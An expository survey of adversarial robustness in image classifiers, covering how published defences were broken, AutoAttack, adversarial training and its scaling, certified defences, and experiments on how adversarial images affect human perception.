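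Another of the defences applied log(exp(y)) to each score y, which mathematically returns y but accidentally made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing this step was enough to break the defence.

A defence called The Odds are Odd failed for a reason other than gradient masking. It tries to detect adversarial images by adding noise and checking how much the network's scores change. This works against attacks that push the network to unusually high confidence or stop just past the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The defence then caught only 10% to 17% of the altered images, although its designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. When Tramèr and colleagues also accounted for the noise in their attack, the defence caught none.

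A third kind of failure needed no perturbation. One defence relied so heavily on random sampling that it misclassified an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could keep submitting the same image until the defence misclassified it.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences. Their results prove that the designers hadn't tested the defences well enough, but not that the ideas behind them are worthless.

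### AutoAttack and the limits of a fixed test

Croce and Hein took a different approach and built a standard test, AutoAttack, that needs no tuning. It combines four attacks:

- **APGD-CE** is projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. The steps start large and shrink when progress slows, and the attack then resumes from the best image so far.
- **Targeted APGD-DLR** uses the same method with a different loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
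- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, instead of the highest loss within the bound.
- **Square Attack** is a black-box attack that uses random search and up to 5,000 queries. It needs no gradient, so masking the gradient doesn't stop it.

The DLR loss solves the problem of multiplied scores. In its basic form, it is

−(correct class's score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

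If the scores are 3, 1 and 0 and "cat" is correct, this is −2/3. It is still −2/3 for scores of 300, 100 and 0, because the factor of 100 cancels out.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. This matters because each attack can fail badly on its own. On one network, APGD-CE left accuracy at 89.5%, while targeted APGD-DLR reduced it to 0%. Croce and Hein tested 49 networks without random components, and all but one had lower robust accuracy than their designers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight.

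"Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks" recommends AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, as a minimum test. It can reveal a weak defence, but passing it doesn't show that a defence is strong, because a new defence may block all four attacks and still fail against an adaptive attack designed for it. Researchers who keep the designs that score best may unintentionally select for such defences.

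AutoAttack can greatly overestimate a defence's robustness. It reduced the accuracy of one k-Winners-Take-All network to 18.50%, but RobustBench lists the lowest known accuracy under attack as 7.40%. Most of the further drop came from running Square Attack 30 times instead of once. Another defence on the same list scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but only 64.20% after adding perturbations transferred from the network it was built on.

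### An ensemble with interpretable gradients

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a defence that seemed to match the best networks without using adversarial training. It shows a network several copies of the image at once, at resolutions from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4 pixels, each with random noise and small shifts. It also uses predictions from the network's intermediate layers, because they had noticed that when an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, its earlier layers often still respond as if to a dog.

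They combined the layers' predictions with a rule called CrossMax:

1. For each layer, subtract its highest score from all its scores, so that no layer can dominate by giving larger numbers.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. For each class, use the third-highest of the remaining scores as the result.

An attacker gains little by making a single layer extremely confident in "car", because one extreme score doesn't determine the third-highest score. If the scores were simply averaged, that one score could decide the outcome.

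Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, against AutoAttack at 8/255. Adding adversarial training raised these figures to 78% and 51%. They also found that attacks on their network produced recognisable pictures of the target class instead of static. They took this as evidence of robustness because they hypothesised that a model whose adversarial perturbations make sense to people will also be hard to fool.

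Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the released code, without adversarial training, and built their attack in stages. In the main stage, they replaced CrossMax with a plain average, computed perturbations on this easier-to-attack network and transferred them to the original. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images after each stage was added.

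| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, transferred from a network without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

CrossMax probably hides the gradient because the result for each class depends on only a few layers at a time, and a small change to the image can change which layers those are. The random noise made this worse by adding spikes across the loss surface.

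The first version of this attack exceeded its own perturbation limit. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that its perturbations could reach 160/255, or 20 times the bound of 8/255, because each stage measured the bound from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. Fort argued that the defence kept some robustness when the attack respected the bound. The corrected results in the table also show some robustness, since a standard network would score close to 0%, but 11.3% is far below the figure from AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test the adversarially trained versions because Fort and Lakshminarayanan hadn't released them.

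The corrected attack is also evidence against treating interpretable perturbations as a sign of robustness. Some of the perturbations looked like the target class but still fooled the network while staying within 8/255.

### MeanSparse and a lost improvement

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) is a small addition to networks that have already had adversarial training. It measures the average and standard deviation of each internal feature on the training images. If a feature's value on a new image is close to the average, MeanSparse replaces it with the average. With an average of 2 and a threshold of 0.2, for example, 1.9 and 2.1 both become 2, but 2.3 stays the same. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little useful information, but an attacker can exploit them.

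This addition raised the accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench from 73.71% to 75.28% under AutoAttack, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. But the replacement, like rounding, has zero slope near the average, and Amini and colleagues acknowledged that it masks gradients. They argued that the improvement was real because it also appeared under black-box attacks and because their own adaptive attack reduced accuracy only slightly.

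RobustBench has since recorded stronger attacks that use BPDA. The table gives its figures for two networks as of April 2026.

| Original network | Original, best known | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

Both networks now score lower with MeanSparse than without it, so there is no longer any evidence that it helps. The difference for the first network is only 0.61 percentage points, and all these figures are upper bounds, so they don't prove that MeanSparse does harm. The fall is much smaller than for the ensemble defence, because the adversarially trained network underneath was still robust.

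### Can AI agents break defences unaided?

Carlini and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether AI agents can break defences without help. They searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code. Most of the code no longer ran, which left 51 working implementations. They added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course. An agent gets the code, a perturbation bound and 1,000 images, and succeeds if its perturbed images reduce the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images.

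In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 real defences and 13 of the 24 simplified exercises. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the exercises but fewer of the real defences (the paper reports 6 in one place and 9 in another). Success on the exercises was therefore a poor guide to how well an agent would handle real research code.

The agents attacked each defence in four steps, and most failures came early. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences to process images correctly, obtained gradients for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13, and made a multi-step attack work on 11. When a defence obfuscated its gradients, the agent never found the right fix. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

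These models are now several generations old, so the results are only a baseline for current agents. The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. If newer agents can reliably break defences, designers could afford to run them against every new defence before publishing it.

### Evidence that would make a new defence credible

A designer has to rule out every attack, because an attacker needs only one that works. A credible paper therefore makes a claim that others can test by stating the perturbation bound, the attacker's access and the accuracy, and by providing code and trained weights. The designer finalises the defence before attacking it with full knowledge of how it works, because any later change calls for a new adaptive attack.

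The attack also needs testing. Zhang and colleagues used a check that retrains a network's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. An attack that can't find these examples is too weak to support any claim of robustness. The original attack on the ensemble defence passed this check only 60% of the time. To avoid repeating their own mistake, Zhang and colleagues saved the altered images and used a separate program to measure them against the originals and classify them.

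If a defence adds something to an existing network, the designer should compute perturbations on the original network and try them on the defended version. This takes little work and would have exposed much of the weakness in the ensemble defence. Similarities to human vision, or perturbations that people can interpret, are reasons to try an idea but not evidence that it works.

Even careful designers can miss an attack on their own defence, so the most convincing evidence that a defence works comes from independent researchers who try to break it and fail. Adversarial training has held up under years of such attempts. Certified defences rely on mathematical proofs instead.

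## Adversarial training and the CIFAR-10 robustness record

Adversarial training perturbs the training images at every step to fool the current version of the network, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the perturbed images correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014 with their one-step attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues replaced the single step with projected gradient descent, and the most robust CIFAR-10 networks still build on their method.

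### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues look for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

L is the loss, y is the correct label of image x, and δ can be any perturbation within the norm bound. The inner maximization is an attack on the network, and the outer minimization is training. If the worst-case loss on an image were close to zero, no perturbation within the bound could make the network misclassify it.

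On CIFAR-10, with a bound of 8/255, one training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and add random noise within the bound.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run seven rounds of projected gradient descent, moving each pixel value by 2 (on the scale from 0 to 255) in each round.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images with their original labels.
4. Move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers this loss.
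5. Discard the attacked images, because the next attack has to target the updated network.

Step 4 treats the perturbation as fixed, although changing the weights can also change which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies ignoring this effect when the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

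The seven rounds might also miss perturbations with much higher loss. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, roughly at right angles to each other, but with nearly the same loss. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

The CIFAR-10 network in "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% against a 20-step attack. This result has held up well. RobustBench now lists the network's robust accuracy as 44.04%, whereas the accuracy of many of the defences in the previous section fell to zero.

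Robustness depends on the strength of the training attack and the size of the network. Networks trained against the one-step attack at this bound had no robustness to projected gradient descent, because they had overfitted to a narrow set of perturbations. Network size matters because a robust decision boundary has to avoid a small box around each image instead of a single point, which requires a more complicated shape. Some small networks that could learn the ordinary task gave every image the same label when trained against the stronger attack.

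### Why training costs nine times as much

Most recent work on CIFAR-10 uses ten attack steps. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measures training compute in forward passes, where one forward pass runs an image through the network once. An ordinary training step uses as much compute as about three forward passes, one for the forward pass itself and about two for the backward pass.

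With a ten-step attack, the count is:

- 20 for the attack, because each step needs a forward pass and a backward pass that computes only the gradient for the pixels, which costs about one
- 1 for the network's output on the clean image, which the attack uses for comparison
- 6 for the weight update, which uses both the clean and the attacked image

The total is 27, nine times the total for ordinary training. Faster versions exist, but the three networks that RobustBench describes as focused on fast adversarial training have robust accuracies of only 43% to 45%.

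### TRADES

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) splits a network's errors under attack into two parts. The natural error is the share of clean images that the network gets wrong. The boundary error is the share of images that it gets right until an attack pushes them across the decision boundary. Mądry and colleagues' network has a natural error of about 13% and a boundary error of about 43%.

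The paper's training method, TRADES, has a loss with a term for each:

loss(clean image, correct label) + β · difference(output for clean image, output for attacked image)

The second term only penalises the network for changing its answer, so it doesn't use the correct label. Programs usually measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose a network gives a clean image of a cat an 80% probability of "cat" and 20% of "dog", and an attack changes this to 50% each. The first term is −ln(0.8), or 0.22. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or 0.19. With β = 5, the total is about 1.19, most of it from the second term.

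On RobustBench, TRADES has a robust accuracy of 53.08% and a clean accuracy of 84.92%. Its robust accuracy is 9 points higher than that of Mądry and colleagues' network, which has the same architecture, and its clean accuracy is 2 points lower.

### Synthetic training images

Adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a ResNet-18 whose robust accuracy on test images peaked soon after 100 passes through the training set, then fell significantly as training continued. Researchers call this robust overfitting. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers add images from diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step.

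Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, switched to a newer diffusion model that produces more realistic images. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 70.69%, 4.58 points above the previous best. They used no outside photographs, so the gain came from generating more variations on the images already in CIFAR-10.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied the share of synthetic training images. With real images alone, their vision transformer had an accuracy of 77.2% on clean images and 56.9% under a 40-step attack. With 90% synthetic images, these figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. Using synthetic images alone gave almost the same result.

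Diffusion models may also help through their internal representations. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports consistent gains from training a classifier to match these representations.

### The record at 8/255

The table shows the main steps in the CIFAR-10 record, with RobustBench's figures.

| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
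|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Training against projected gradient descent | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra images and a larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic images instead of outside photographs | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million better synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images and a larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |

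The last row shows Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, which was still the most robust on RobustBench in April 2026. Its MeanSparse version had scored higher, but that score did not hold up under a stronger attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) notes that the newest network on the list dates from 2024, so the ranking may no longer reflect current research.

At least one published result is higher. Wu and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 74.97% under AutoAttack and a clean accuracy of 95.76%, after training a large vision transformer for 10,000 epochs. RobustBench doesn't list this network. The result is plausible, because the network uses ordinary TRADES training and has no added component that would hide its gradients. But Wu and colleagues measured the accuracy themselves, and 1.26 points is a small lead.

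### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether robust accuracy was still far from 100% because nobody had trained at a large enough scale. They trained eight networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. They also varied image quality, using seven image sets with Fréchet inception distances (FID) from 1.65 to 35.54. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower value is better. The study took more than 230 training runs.

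They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images. For synthetic images with a perfect FID of 0, it is

loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last is a floor that no amount of scaling removes. Worse images raise the floor by a factor of (1 + FID)^0.16, and they also change the middle term.

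For the largest network and 100 million images of the best available quality, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56, for a total loss of 0.73. A straight line fitted to the results, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss, converts this loss to an accuracy of 71%. Doubling both the network and the dataset takes four times the computation and raises accuracy by only about 2 percentage points.

With an unlimited network and unlimited perfect data, only the floor of 0.48 remains, which corresponds to 89.8%, the predicted plateau near 90%. With the highest-quality images in the study, the floor is 0.56 and the plateau is only about 84%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human level, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors.

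The formula is accurate for short extrapolations. It predicted that the previous record network, with 267 million weights, was too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%.

The estimate of 10³⁰ is much less certain. The largest training run used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extends the curve by a factor of about a billion. Small errors also have large effects near a plateau. By the fitted formula, going from 88% to 89% would multiply the computation by about 1,200. A second version of the formula, which fits the results about as well, has a floor of 0.52 and a plateau of about 87%, so under that version no amount of computation would reach 88%.

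The constants also describe only TRADES training of one family of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and a better method could change them. The extrapolation is good evidence that more computation alone won't close the gap, but it can't establish exactly how much computation would be needed or prove that perfect robustness is impossible. Bartoldson and colleagues did find a separate reason for a limit, which is that some attacked images no longer clearly show the labelled object.

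### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks seldom report how accurate the same network would be without adversarial training. Bunzel collected this comparison for 186 networks from RobustBench. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points.

| Test | Average clean accuracy of robust networks | Gap to the best ordinary network | Gap to an ordinary network of the same or similar design |
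|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 |

The ten most robust networks do better but still trail the best ordinary network by 5.85 points on CIFAR-10 and 21.21 on CIFAR-100. The last column isolates the effect of adversarial training better than the one before it, but about half of its comparisons use a related design because nobody has published a figure for the exact one. It may also understate the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because many robust networks learned from millions of synthetic images that the ordinary networks didn't have.

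### Is the trade-off inherent?

The main argument that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is inherent relies on features that are accurate but fragile. In an example from Ilyas and colleagues, a classifier can use two measurements. One is almost never wrong but is fragile, so a robust classifier has to ignore it and use the other, which is 84% accurate. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues (2019) that reaches the same conclusion. These arguments prove that some tasks require a choice between accuracy and robustness, but not that recognising photographs is one of them.

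Accuracy and robustness don't have to conflict on photographs, at least when perturbations are small. People label clean images accurately and mostly give the same answers after an attack, so enough information to label the images correctly must survive the perturbation. Pang and colleagues (2022) argue that a better definition of robustness could reconcile it with accuracy.

The record suggests that much of the loss in clean accuracy from adversarial training comes from too little data and too small networks. Between 2017 and 2024, the best robust accuracy rose by 30 points while clean accuracy rose by more than 6. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, which used adversarial training throughout, adding synthetic images raised clean accuracy by 17 points. Small networks trained without extra data still lose a lot of clean accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists one established method with 81.11%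 clean and 50.09% robust accuracy on a ResNet-18 variant, while an ordinary ResNet-18 gets about 93% clean accuracy.

But for a given network and dataset, designers usually have to choose between clean and robust accuracy. A stronger robustness penalty can even lower both. When Wu and colleagues raised the TRADES weight β from 3 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 94.35% to 93.07% and robust accuracy from 71.31% to 70.69%. Another approach combines a robust network with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS, a combination of this kind on RobustBench, has 95.19% clean accuracy, which is higher than the record holder's, and 69.71% robust accuracy, which is lower.

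### Randomized smoothing

Certified defences can prove that a model is robust on a particular image, which adversarial training can't do because a better attack may still exist. The best-known is randomized smoothing, for which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), by Cohen and colleagues, gave a simple formula for the guarantee.

The method takes any classifier and builds a new one from it. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, labels each copy with the original classifier, and returns the most common label. If the top label has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

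R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the answer. As before, Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28.

If σ = 0.25 and the network labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog", R is 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32. If the shares are 99% and 1%, R is 0.58, which exceeds the usual L2 bound of 0.5.

The proof is based on the worst classifier that fits these probabilities. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and a perturbation moves the whole cloud. For this classifier, all of the 10% labelled "dog" lies on the side the attacker is moving towards, behind a flat boundary 1.28σ from the centre. Until the cloud has moved that far, more than half of it is still on the "cat" side. Without more information about the classifier, no larger radius can be guaranteed.

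Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so programs estimate it by sampling. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes the usual procedure, which uses one set of noisy copies to pick the top label and another to find a lower bound on its probability. If the network labels all 1,000 copies "cat", the bound at 99.9% confidence is 99.3%, and the radius is 2.46σ. Using 100,000 copies raises the radius only to 3.81σ.

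This makes certification slow and leaves a small chance of a false certificate. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that certifying an image takes thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes and that the rate of false certificates is usually below 0.1%.

The guarantee is also weaker against an attacker with an L-infinity bound. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.74. With σ = 0.5, certifying that radius requires the top label to have a probability of about 99.98% under noise heavy enough to hide much of the picture.

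### Other certificates and recent results

A Lipschitz network gives a guarantee without sampling because its design limits how fast its scores can change as the image changes. If the gap between the two highest scores is 1 and can shrink by at most 2 for each unit of L2 distance, no perturbation shorter than 0.5 can change the label. *LipNeXt* extends this approach to networks with billions of weights. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that smoothing works in a similar way, since Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed probability can't change by more than 1/σ per unit of distance.

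*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compared smoothing and Lipschitz certificates on one network that labels every pixel of an image. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 samples to do better than the Lipschitz certificate, which was over 2,000 times faster at equal robustness.

According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), smoothing and Lipschitz networks now give the best certified results for L2 perturbations. A third approach calculates limits on the effect of every perturbation, layer by layer. It can certify L-infinity bounds directly, but mostly on small networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still uses a seven-layer network at 8/255, in line with other recent work.

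RobustBench includes one network with robustness proofs at 8/255. Its certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a proof succeeds, is 32.24%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures. This narrow range comes with a clean accuracy of only 44.73%.

Certified accuracy also falls quickly as the bound grows. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists earlier CIFAR-10 results for the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. The best method in its list certified 69.8% of images at a bound of 0.5 and 29.2% at a bound of 3. Without noisy images in training, it certified only about 10%. The paper reports that its own method achieves higher accuracy and certifies images nearly ten times faster.

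### ImageNet and CLIP

ImageNet tests at 4/255 usually run AutoAttack on 5,000 images. In October 2022, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* claimed a record robust accuracy of 38.61%. In Bunzel's 2026 comparison, a large Swin transformer with MeanSparse has the highest robust accuracy, 62.12%, and a clean accuracy of 78.80%. MeanSparse lost its advantage on CIFAR-10 under stronger attacks, so the 62.12% figure may also be too high.

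Robust image encoders could protect many systems at once. In the survey *Safety in Embodied AI*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note that weaknesses in encoders such as CLIP spread to every system that uses them. Adversarial fine-tuning aims to remove these weaknesses in the encoder itself by training an already trained encoder further on attacked images.

### Other norms and larger bounds

Training against one norm gives only partial protection against another. An L2 bound of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single pixel value by half its range, about 16 times as much as an L-infinity bound of 8/255 allows. Training only within the L-infinity bound never includes such a large change. Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST network, which they trained against L-infinity attacks, also kept good accuracy under fairly large L2 perturbations, but they tested it only with projected gradient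 descent. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench networks under several norms and reports worst-case failures that testing with one norm had hidden.

Protection also weakens as the perturbation bound grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for a small CIFAR-10 network with ten-step adversarial training. Robust accuracy was 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, compared with 10% for random guessing.

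## Adversarial images shown to people

The robust accuracies in the previous sections are based on the assumption that people would still give every perturbed image its original label. Researchers have tested this assumption by showing such images to people. It mostly holds for perturbations computed on standard networks, although these can shift people's answers slightly. It is less reliable for perturbations computed on robust networks, because those perturbations sometimes make one animal look like another.

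### Images shown for a fraction of a second

An image counts as an adversarial example only if people label it correctly, which makes it hard to define one that fools people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) treated the original photograph's label as correct, because people with enough time generally still gave the perturbed image that label. They then tested whether perturbations caused more mistakes when people saw the images only briefly.

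Nobody can compute gradients through a person's brain, so the researchers computed each perturbation on ten ImageNet networks at once and relied on it transferring to people. They also added a layer that blurs the outer parts of the image, as the eye does. They used an ε of 32/255, four times the usual limit on CIFAR-10 and large enough to make the perturbation visible.

The 38 participants saw each image for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns. They then chose between two labels: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. Some photographs had no perturbation, some had one that pushed networks towards the other label, and some had the same kind of perturbation turned upside down. An upside-down perturbation adds just as much noise but almost never fools a network.

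People made more mistakes when the perturbation was upright than when it was upside down. In a later analysis, reported in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 4 to 9 percentage points. Accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation in 61 of 91 cases, counting each participant once for each pair of labels they worked on.

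In another test, Elsayed and colleagues offered participants only two labels, both wrong. For example, they might show an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", with an ε of 40/255, and offer "cat" and "dog". Participants chose the attack's target label more than half the time for all three pairs of labels, so the perturbation did more than make the image harder to see. The bias was significant in quick answers but not in slow ones.

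These images rarely fooled people who had unlimited time. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with 50 participants and no time limit, error rates were 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% with the control. They acknowledged that a large perturbation may simply hide the parts of a photograph that distinguish a cat from a dog, and that this could explain some of the original effect.

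### A small bias without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then looked for an influence too weak to change the label. They showed participants two perturbed versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a certain class. The perturbations had an ε of 2, 4, 8 or 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. The table describes the three main experiments, using cats as the example. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for how far the share of choices matching the networks exceeded 50%.

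| The two images | Question | Participants | Bias in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat, perturbed to be more cat-like and less cat-like to networks | Which is more cat-like? | 389 | 3 to 5 |
| Another object, perturbed towards "cat", and with that perturbation mirrored | Which is more cat-like? | 396 | 5 to 7 |
| Another object, perturbed towards "cat" and towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like, or more truck-like? | 389 | 5 to 7 |

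Each experiment rules out an explanation that the others leave open. In the first, participants might have picked the sharper picture, and in the second, they might have noticed that one picture was more distorted. In the third, participants chose differently between the same two pictures depending on the question, so they can't always have been choosing the sharper or less distorted one. But the question is odd, because neither picture of an omelette, for example, looks like a cat.

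Even an ε of 2 had a measurable effect. In the third experiment, participants chose the image that matched the attack 52% of the time, while a network not used to compute the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. These rates are what we would expect if the perturbation determined 4% of the participants' choices and 71% of the network's, and the rest were made at random. When participants classified single images, they made few mistakes even at an ε of 16. The perturbations therefore influence people, but the effect is visible only when the main content of the image doesn't determine the answer.

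In a further experiment, 396 participants compared perturbations from vision transformers with perturbations from convolutional networks and more often chose the transformer version as closer to the target class. The transformer perturbations contained more edges, and participants' preferences correlated weakly with the difference in edge strength. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people and networks respond to some of the same subtle statistics of natural images.

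The results of these experiments depend on the answers people can choose from, as an earlier disagreement shows. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict the label a network would give to a strange image, including collages and pictures resembling television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that the agreement was weak, varied greatly between images, and fell to near chance once they controlled for the selection of images and the answers on offer. People may have made educated guesses from colour or other superficial features, without seeing in the image the object named by the network's label. The experiments with paired images are less open to this objection because both versions come from the same photograph.

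### Why robust networks produce more convincing perturbations

Standard networks rely partly on non-robust features, so an attacker can fool them with patterns that look like noise to people. An adversarially trained network ignores many of these features. To change its answer with a perturbation of the same maximum size, the attacker has to alter edges, textures and colours that people use too. The perturbation can then add recognisable features of another class, such as those of a dog to an image of a horse.

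Attacking several networks at once seems to help for a similar reason. Elsayed and colleagues perturbed a photograph of a cat that already looked a little like a dog, using between one and ten networks. The more networks they used, the more dog-like the result became. A pattern that fools ten networks can't depend on the quirks of one. This was an informal demonstration on a single image, so it only illustrates the idea.

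Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) computed perturbations on robust networks in *Strong and precise modulation of human percepts via robustified ANNs*. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the results show that perturbations with a small L2 norm can fool people on high-resolution ImageNet photographs, and that those from robust networks do so more easily. Extra viewing time may not help people find the right category, whereas the effect of the briefly shown images mostly disappeared when people could look for longer.

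In experiments on monkeys, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that adversarial images also affect neurons in the visual system. Their paper, *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, compares these neurons with the internal units of robust networks. If those units are as robust as the neurons, the stability of human vision probably depends on how the brain combines and checks the neurons' signals, rather than on unusually robust neurons.

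*Adversarial images for the primate brain* (2020) trained a network to imitate face-selective neurons in macaques and used it to shift photographs towards another category. Both people and monkeys responded as the network predicted, but the alterations were easy to see. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that images designed with adversarially trained networks control neurons more strongly than images designed with standard networks.

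### The images that lost their label

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether the attacks in a standard robustness test also change what people see. Their best network classified 73.71% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three people labelled the perturbed versions of the other 2,629 images, rated their confidence as low or high, and then labelled the originals. GPT-4, a vision-language model, was a fourth rater for the perturbed images.

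Bartoldson and colleagues called a perturbed image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong label as the network. The researchers call these images "deceptive" because they clearly show an object of the wrong class. The other invalid images are "ambiguous" and show nothing clearly.

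An invalid image isn't an adversarial example by the usual definition. If a perturbed image of a horse looks like a dog to people, a network that answers "dog" agrees with them, but the test still counts the answer as an error. The same problem can occur in training. The researchers show a horse that looks partly like a dog after the ten-step attack used in adversarial training, although the network is still trained to label it a horse.

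The table shows the effect of leaving out the invalid images. The estimates for people assume they would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right.

| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 images without the invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person, estimated | 90.46% | 96.46% |

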